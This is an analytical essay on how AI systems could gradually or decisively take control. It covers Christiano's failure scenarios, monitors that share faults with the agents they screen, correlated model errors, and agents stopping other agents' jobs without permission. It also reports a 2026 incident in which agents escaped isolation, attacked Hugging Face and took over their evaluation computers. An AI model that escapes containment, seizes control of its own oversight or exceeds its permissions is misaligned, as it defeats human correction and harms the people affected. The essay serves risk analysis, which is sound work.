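Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that most of these objections concern only the first superhuman systems. People will keep building more capable ones, because some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard to achieve, and competition makes others harder over time. For example, a party might win an election by using AI to place advertisements, but once its opponents do the same, it needs a better system to win again. Eventually, Jenner and Treutlein argue, people will want AI to do things that are harder than disempowering humanity. Their argument requires only that some valuable tasks have plenty of room for improvement, and they think taking over the world is another task with plenty of room.

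If they are right, Grace's objections mostly bear on when AI becomes dangerous. A commenter answered that this assumes the rest of the world doesn't change. As AI improves, people also gain experience in controlling it, and they can use some AI systems to keep others in check, so the ability needed for a takeover keeps rising. The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men carrying swords, crossbows and lances. A far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire, but no single soldier today could take over even a small city.

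One of the two researchers conceded that the response hadn't addressed this well. This researcher expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and saw using AI to supervise AI as a crux. They considered something like Part I of Christiano's account the more robust worry, since it could happen even if no AI system could break out and the systems were bad at cooperating against humanity.

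Better defences may do less to prevent a gradual accumulation of influence than a sudden takeover. Better tools do help people compete with AI agents for jobs. But using AI to guard against AI also means handing over another role. A bank that has an AI auditor check its AI lender is safer from sudden theft, but it has now delegated the audit as well as the lending. That is worthwhile if the auditor is trustworthy, though an untrustworthy one makes it easier for the bank to lose control gradually, even as it makes a takeover by the lender harder.

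### Could one project still pull ahead?

One argument for a gradual route is that smooth progress would keep any one AI system from getting far enough ahead to take the decisive route. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

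Leads of that length are fairly normal in technology. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones, so it wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Investors could fund it while it sold little. Leaks might not end the lead either, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

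A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose rivals make 100 discoveries a year and the leading company has hoarded 300 that they lack, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the rivals need only 0.3 years to make 300 discoveries. The speed-up cuts the lead needed for conquest from 30 years to 3, but it also cuts the company's lead from 3 years to 0.3, so the company is no closer to a decisive strategic advantage.

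To stay three years ahead at the new pace, the company would need to hoard 3,000 discoveries. That is very hard if most of its progress comes from public research, which helps its rivals just as much. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars speeding up mainly because a strong wind is blowing on both.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. If one company made 30 per cent of the strategically important progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. Spying and leaks also might not speed up as much as research does. But the correction makes the decisive route harder under smooth progress and doesn't affect the gradual route. By then, he considered a version of Part II of Christiano's essay the most plausible path to disaster. He also imagined a company already controlled by AI systems gaining power over the American government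 through lobbying and activism. This would require great political skill, but not weapons 30 years ahead of everyone else's.

### The work Anthropic handed over in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does. Handing over AI research is especially consequential because whoever does it shapes the next systems. Anthropic warned that if AI systems came to build their successors alone, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose ..." (quoted in The Decoder).

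Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. AI "collaborates" when it performs large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached one of these two levels. None had reached the top of the scale, where AI would find a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records.

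The figures for code are higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80 per cent, and Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude made over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. These figures measure who wrote the code, so Claude counts as the author even when a programmer requested the feature and rejected two versions before accepting the third.

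The amount of code isn't a good measure of research either. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and although Claude had checked his mathematics, no other person had.

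In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Christiano expected AI to do best at this kind of task.

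The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's overall progress had only doubled, which fits Grace's point that a large project speeds up much less than its individual members do.

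Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that information about what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is the kind of hoarding that Kokotajlo described, although it would widen Anthropic's lead only if its rivals sped up less. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

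People still mostly chose the goals of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still far behind them at choosing goals. It compared this to a career in which a new employee repairs a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why the network is slow, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

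That division may not last. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone was also doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. A system that works for a day between checks makes many more choices of its own than one that works for four minutes.

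An AI system can lead a piece of work under supervision without controlling its purpose. A researcher who asks Claude to make a training run use less memory has chosen the aim, can reject the result and can give the next task to someone else. The 26 per cent figure is therefore good evidence for the delegation premise but provides very little evidence about retention.

The supervision relied heavily on automation. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

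## Does the gradual route still end in force?

If the same fault or motive affects both a company's automated monitor and the agents it screens, the monitor will fail just when people need it. Christiano ends *What failure looks like* with this danger on the scale of a whole society. He calls it a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time and people depend on them too heavily to recover.

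### When many systems fail at once

In Christiano's essay, influence-seeking systems behave well at first because good behavior gains them influence, and a system that misbehaves alone risks losing its position. Their incentives change once many systems failing together would cause a collapse from which people could not recover. A system may then gain more influence by securing a place in the world after the collapse than by continuing to serve its owners.

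Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery is harder at such times, so that is when it is likely to first become impossible. The crisis also sets off the first failures. Suppose an attack cuts off a third of a country's electricity. The AI system that runs the grid's switches wasn't trained on such conditions and disconnects the wrong districts. Freight systems lose contact with their warehouses, and lending systems stop credit to every firm that misses a delivery. Frightened people then stay at home or hoard fuel, which makes the disruption worse.

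None of those failures requires a system that seeks influence. People can repair the machines and start again after an ordinary disaster, but Christiano expected that in this case some sophisticated systems would be working to keep whatever they had gained in the confusion. He thought people probably couldn't get rid of them.

He also described a quieter version, in which police forces, ministries and armies become so automated that a leader's authority depends on a long chain of systems. If a general gives an order and nothing happens, her demand for an explanation passes through the same systems. Influence-seekers might also win without open disobedience, by staying within the law or by deceiving people.

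### Who ends up with the weapons

A Vox article by Dylan Matthews interpreted the first half of Christiano's essay as describing human irrelevance rather than extinction. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's wording systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved. Shulman said that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood. He said the word "influence" had suggested persuasion, but he considered control of the military a central example of influence.

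Christiano still didn't want to emphasise armies. He expected failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose control than losing an outright war. He worried that talk of such a war would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI systems might act earlier or use other tools, since humanity isn't united in practice, but he said readers should know that the systems still end up controlling the means of coercive force. Christiano conceded that he had been unclear about the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

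Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, but he didn't consider them a short-term concern in Part I, where systems pursue poor measures of what people want. He thought developers could probably train a system to take actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. Such a system would avoid killing people, because that would look terrible, but the videos would still look fine after society had gone badly off course. Shulman asked why the system wouldn't tamper with the camera, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano replied that most ways of doing so pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise, so training could penalise them. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

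Even so, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because people could still change the outcome then. He thought that by the time robot armies are killing people, it is far too late, and that most of the blame belongs to whatever let things get out of control.

On this account, the gradual route postpones the seizure and makes it easier. The systems don't have to capture weapons from people defending them, because people have already put the systems in charge of the weapons. But the account then has to assume that people will delegate control of the military as well as civilian work such as lending. Governments may keep military command in human hands long after they have handed over most civilian work.

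Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that AI systems would need an army at all. She could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion and manipulation, with killing people an afterthought once machines could replace their labour. People might even agree to their own deaths without understanding what they had agreed to. If the takeover did involve force, most of it might be humans fighting humans. A ban on robot soldiers would not prevent this, since human soldiers could obey a president who does whatever an AI adviser suggests. But the AI systems would have to persuade nearly everyone who could organise resistance, or enough people to overpower the rest.

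Christiano was more explicit about the military in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He said that unless people were really careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. Whether this led to violence would depend partly on how people responded. Trying to turn off systems that would act to keep themselves running could lead to open conflict, but by default he imagined people making little effort to resist. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions have no effect and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. If people didn't resist, the systems might never use force, much as a strong country need not invade a weak one that accepts its ultimatum.

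### Would powerful systems police one another?

Richard Ngo did not see why influence-seekers would want a collapse. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards against catastrophe. He pointed out that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once. He argued that simultaneous coups are still not likely, because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and commitments that would hold after the existing order collapsed.

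Wei Dai answered that a collapse might be a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within existing institutions. AI systems might expect people to take back what they had lost, or see a chance to seize resources that people still owned. They might also expect frightened people to give them more power to deal with the emergency. Dai cited China's warlord era as a precedent, because many military commanders became independent rulers then without especially strong agreement among them. He thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because a coup wouldn't serve their values better than the power they already have.

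Suppose a system has 10 units of influence, expects 15 if a collapse succeeds, and will lose everything if it joins a collapse that fails. It should join only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. A minor system that has 2 units and could also end up with 15 should join if the chance is above about 13 per cent. Ngo is therefore right that the most influential systems should be the most reluctant, but a collapse could begin with less influential ones. Dai's first reason also matters a great deal. If the large system expects people to cut its influence from 10 units to 3, its threshold for joining falls from two-thirds to 20 per cent.

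The chance of success depends on how many other systems join. Ngo assumes a system can't count on the others without something like a binding agreement. Dai assumes a public event can replace the agreement. When a central government is visibly failing, each commander can see that loyalty is worth less and that his neighbours can see it too. A war or a large cyberattack could serve as the same signal to AI systems.

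The Chinese commanders already had troops when central authority broke down after 1916, an advantage that many AI systems would lack. Ngo similarly thought that systems with about as much power as today's companies would find it difficult to coordinate a catastrophe against opposition, while systems with as much power as countries would find it fairly easy. Uncoordinated defection can also destroy a government without leaving the defectors securely in charge. The warlords spent years fighting one another, and by 1928 the Nationalists had reunited most of China, at least in name.

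Dai asked whether unaligned systems would eventually reach the necessary level of power. Ngo thought they probably would but was quite uncertain. He said it depended on whether attack was easier than defence, what proportion of powerful systems were mostly aligned, how the systems governed themselves and how compatible their preferences were with ours. Dai added that systems might leave people alone because they expected to gain most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad. Ngo replied that he was mostly questioning whether things would go wrong in this particular way. His objection therefore offers limited comfort, because systems that police one another would prevent a violent collapse but would be protecting an order in which they already held most of the influence.

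Dai also suggested that AI systems might coordinate far better than people by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another. They might then be able to make the commitments that Ngo thought they would need. Christiano thought such coordination would worsen the risks he described but was not a necessary part of them.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

The correlation premise can hold without any agreement between AI systems, because a shared flaw can also make their departures from human interests add up. There is good evidence that language models share many flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer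 to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Asking several models is less useful when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. Some of the wrong answers would probably have fooled human lawyers too, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that models are more alike than people.

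*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does make a comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and every pair has an error correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the average error = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*),

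where *σ*² is the variance of one forecaster's error. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only about 15 per cent, and averaging a thousand such models reduces it by 23 per cent. For people with a correlation of 0.2, the reductions are 53 and 80 per cent. The human figure comes from earlier research, however, and the difficulty of the questions affects the result. When something very surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

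Models can also make the same choice when it would be better to differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same record and each chose between two options. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6 tasks on average when they saw only the record, and 5.12 when all nine agents also saw the same number. When each agent saw a different number instead, the average was 7.25, and this small difference broke up some of the uniformity in their choices. Agents running on another model, Haiku, all chose the same option in every condition.

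These studies support the premise well for the version of the gradual route in which AI systems don't seek power. If most banks' systems misjudge the same borrowers, those borrowers can't get a loan anywhere, whatever the systems' aims. The studies support the premise less directly for Part II of Christiano's account, because AI systems getting the same legal question wrong is very different from their turning against people in the same week.

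Similarity between AI systems could still make mass defection more likely. Suppose each of 100 systems has a 10 per cent chance of defecting in a given crisis. If they decide independently, there is practically no chance that more than half defect. If they are copies that always decide alike, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them defect, even without communicating. There is also a 90 per cent chance that none defect, so similarity makes failures larger rather than more frequent.

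### Can they act together?

Teams of well-behaved agents can produce bad results without any agent intending them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

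With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

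Much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for just one model. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought most teams close to the single agents' scores. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably do this.

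The agents' failures added up because each agent kept to its own job. There was no conspiracy to suppress, and the remedy was simple. But it needed someone who designed the team and had authority over all of it, and no one has that position in an economy where thousands of firms deploy their own agents.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to that situation by giving each user a separate agent. They tested 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen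 models often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission, roughly four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. (Another AI model judged whether there was permission, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

Such agents would be bad at conspiring, which seems to favour Ngo, but they would also be bad at policing one another, since that requires agents to look after something that isn't their own job. Their clumsiness may also be only a temporary safeguard. In another setting, where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent.

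AI agents had already acted together on a much larger scale in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, dividing the tasks among themselves. The agents also took over the computers running their evaluation, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) recount in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In Christiano's view, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

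The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can join in a large unauthorised action. Those agents had a common task, though, whereas the agents in Paliskara and colleagues' study served users with competing wishes. A common task may arise easily. In Filan's interview, Christiano imagined a world in which every AI system wants a good performance review in three years, and people check on the systems only through other AI systems that want the same. All of them would gain from seizing control of the reviews, even if they shared no deeper goal and had never wanted influence for its own sake.

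It is less clear what the AI systems would do next. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that an AI that had secured its reward might not care about controlling anything more. He thinks many people doubt that such an incident could grow until humanity could not recover. The systems might instead keep expanding their control to stop people from taking the reward away.

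### How gradual does Christiano now expect events to be?

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real risk was much lower because developers would not go that fast, but he still considered it exceptionally high.

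Christiano stressed that any estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is a subjective opinion. In September he had put that chance at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By his November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1.

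His expectations about speed have changed even more. In 2021 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI could take over most human work within ten years, and about 50 per cent within forty. In the interview with Patel, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He said his most obvious mistake was expecting much slower progress. He worries about the short term mainly because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. Infobae reports that in two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

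This brings him much closer to the decisive route than he was in 2019, when he described AI spreading through companies and governments for years before control failed. He now thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and his second lecture discussed hacking, persuasion, drones, robots and new weapons. The gradual stage may last only months and take place largely inside AI companies, as they hand over their own research to AI.

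Christiano's view of the underlying mechanism has changed less. He still worries about systems that learn to get high scores and behave acceptably while people can correct them, but stop behaving acceptably once they can get more by taking control. His 2019 essay also allowed for a faster version.

His one-in-three estimate assumes that nobody slows development, and he wants developers to slow down. A slowdown would give companies and governments more time to study and correct AI systems, but also more time to put them in charge of lending, policing and military command. Even if it prevented a sudden takeover, it could still let them gain influence gradually.

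## Why would people not take the influence back?

A society that loses influence to AI systems slowly has time to notice. If the systems need thirty years to move from lending to policing to military command, voters will have six or seven elections in which to object. The premise that people could not take the influence back is therefore harder to defend for gradual accumulation than for a decisive takeover.

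Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual loss of influence would let people watch the problem develop, understand it much better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to help solve it. People have to work in advance on the risk of an AI takeover, or of a coup by people using AI, because once either becomes obvious, whoever is behind it will be pushing hard to finish, and it may be too late to respond. Davidson takes this difference as a reason to put off work on gradual disempowerment. He adds that if everyone really were about to lose everything, they would have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

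A gradual shift gives people time to take the influence back only if they can tell that something is wrong and can stop it without doing themselves too much harm. Christiano doubted in 2019 that they could do either.

### Countries that put on the brakes

Christiano expected some states to slow their adoption of AI and then fall behind, both economically and militarily. Suppose Denmark keeps people in charge of lending, power grids and armies, and its economy grows by 3 per cent a year, while its neighbours hand those jobs to AI systems and grow by 10 per cent. After 20 years Danes are 80 per cent richer, but their neighbours' economies have almost quadrupled relative to Denmark's, and so has the military spending those neighbours can afford.

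Davidson thought the few leading countries could hold back together, because governments can regulate the companies and truthful AI could help everyone coordinate. He compared their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side would gain by cheating in a single round but may cooperate because the other can punish cheating in later rounds.

Suppose each of two countries gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Each values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's. Holding back forever is then worth 30. Racing is worth only 14, because the other country joins in after a year and the racer gets 1 a year from then on. But suppose racing has a chance *q* of producing a lead that the other country can never close, so that the racer keeps getting 5 every year. Racing is then worth 14 + 36*q*, which is more than holding back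 is worth if *q* is above about 44 per cent.

Different payoffs would change the threshold, but an agreement always gets harder to keep as a permanent lead becomes more likely. An agreement is therefore safest when progress is smooth, because a decisive lead is then hard to hold. It also requires each country to see what the other is doing, but a ministry can hand decisions to an AI system without anyone abroad noticing.

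In September 2026 Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Trump and Xi, two of the people Davidson had in mind, were talking, but Trump at least gave Christiano's reason for not slowing down.

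### Richer, and unsure what is wrong

Christiano thought people might never agree that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it and push for reform, but the reforms would be badly aimed. Angry voters might demand a cap on electricity bills, for instance, and leave Gannet in charge of the meters. Intellectual elites would be unsure whether matters were good or bad, since people really would be getting richer for a while. What they could see would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and they could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

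He also thought that people might not take expensive measures until a clear warning shot, a failure bad enough to alarm everyone but still recoverable. If companies are good at catching and fixing small failures, a medium-sized one may never happen, and people will have less reason to make large repairs.

In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), Richard Ngo describes a more general reason why people might give up too much. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn hostile. People can measure the gains from efficiency straight away, but losing autonomy does them no harm until someone turns hostile. His example is free trade, which moved so much American manufacturing abroad that most US military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Ngo responds to the objection that mutual dependence makes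 war less likely by arguing that the United States relies on China for industrial and military goods more than China relies on it.

Ngo mostly leaves readers to apply this to AI, but the grid operator that uses Gannet faces a similar choice. Suppose keeping 200 engineers who can work the switches by hand costs £20 million a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of having to manage without Gannet, and failing to do so would cost £5 billion, the engineers are worth £50 million a year. The finance director will probably still let them go, because she can look up the £20 million but the 1 per cent is somebody's guess.

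At first, AI systems also depend on people, who make their chips and mend their cables. The dependence becomes as one-sided as in Ngo's example only when machines do that work too. *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that power could by default end up with a few organisations or with AI itself, but argues that people and legislators can still decide how much efficiency to give up for safety and autonomy. They can, but Ngo's argument suggests that they will usually be weighing a measurable gain in efficiency against a risk that is hard to measure.

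### The point of no return

An operator can become dependent on an AI system without any dramatic event. Suppose a grid operator has 200 engineers and needs 100 of them to run the grid by hand. It lets an AI system called Gannet run the grid and stops replacing engineers who leave. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, the number falls below 100 in the seventh year. Gannet may behave perfectly until the fifteenth year, but by then the operator can't run the grid without it.

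Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people making plans should care most about what he calls the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may come years before AI systems hold any political power. He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

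The economic and persuasion examples both fit the gradual route, and no AI system seizes anything in either. But Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by what researchers who worry about AI can do. They might lose all their influence while voters kept theirs and still threw out any government that automated their jobs. The irreversibility premise needs a stronger condition, that nobody can reverse the process. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might be lost over several years, perhaps starting years ago, so the point of no return may not have a single date.

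He offers no way to recognise the point before it passes, but the grid example suggests one. The operator can add up how long it would take to notice a fault and agree to act, then compare the total with how long it will have enough engineers. If noticing takes three years and agreeing takes two, it still has about 118 engineers when it acts. If noticing takes five years instead, it has 96 and is too late. It could also run the grid without Gannet for one weekend a year and see what breaks. Hiring ten engineers a year would be a cheap way to keep the number from ever falling below 100, so that the operator could still choose to run the grid without Gannet.

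A drill tests only one organisation at a time, though. The operator might get through its weekend without Gannet because the AI systems at the banks, ports and telephone companies were all still working. Drills also don't help with Kokotajlo's political examples. For those, the best sign may be whether governments still sometimes pass measures that the AI industry opposes. If they do, the point has probably not passed. If they don't, the reason is harder to know, since a parliament may also reject a bill because its members think it is bad.

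### Would people stand by?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues make people far too passive. He objects that both include only feedback that reinforces the risk, so that each loss makes the next more likely, and leave out feedback that would slow the process down. He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers a metaphor from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

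The feedback that Jedlička says is missing starts with people acting on what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail by taking out their money. Similarly, workers may blame AI for redundancies caused by bad management, and organise against AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers were. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI.

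He then expects conflict. People whose living depends on the AI industry might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence. The outcome would differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different. Jedlička even imagines a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to change or stop AI development before such a system exists, possibly preventing a disaster that many people had expected.

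This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider political resistance and doubted that it would keep working. Jedlička notes that they also expect security forces with AI to hold off a revolution. His historical cases don't settle whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines, failed to get rid of them. In 1812 the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, and many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. But labour was so cheap that the machines had saved those farmers very little. Where a machine is much better than the people it replaces, resistance has to overcome a much larger incentive to use it.

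Those labourers also lived in an economy that needed them, under a government whose soldiers were people. A protest movement may need to win while both conditions still hold. Conflict could even end them sooner, since a government that fears its citizens has a reason to automate its police.

One of Jedlička's own mechanisms supports the irreversibility premise. Early decisions about a technology can be very hard to undo, as when Parliament settled Britain's railway gauge in 1846, and he expects early choices about AI to persist too. He also concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past societies' success in correcting their mistakes doesn't guarantee that people could do the same with cleverer machines. His critique suggests that a smooth, unopposed loss of human influence is less likely, but it doesn't settle who would win the resulting conflict.

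### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace's comparison with corporations is a useful test of the irreversibility premise, because people have so far mostly kept corporations under control. Possible reasons she suggests are that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and that corporations may not be clever or coherent enough to take over.

The East India Company started as a trading business in 1600 and gradually gained power until, two centuries later, it governed much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament began to restrict the company in 1773 and took over its territory in 1858, after a huge rebellion. So people can take influence back from a very powerful organisation, though here it took 85 years and the influence went to the British state rather than to Indians. It helped that the company needed Parliament to renew its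 charter, and that its directors and officers were British subjects who obeyed when Parliament took over.

| Check | How it limits a corporation | Would it limit AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Employees can refuse orders, strike, leak documents or resign. | Not once AI systems do the work. Developers could train systems to refuse bad orders, but that relies on alignment. |
| Law | Courts can fine a company, jail its managers or order its closure. | Partly. Owners and developers would still fear punishment, but someone has to be able to carry out an order to close a system. |
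| Limited speed | Large decisions take months, so regulators and rivals have time to respond. | Only if governments impose delays, which cost money and put the country at a disadvantage. |
| Limited coherence | Departments compete, and managers pursue their own careers. | To some extent for now. AI agents have coordinated badly in several tests, but hundreds joined in the attack on Hugging Face. |

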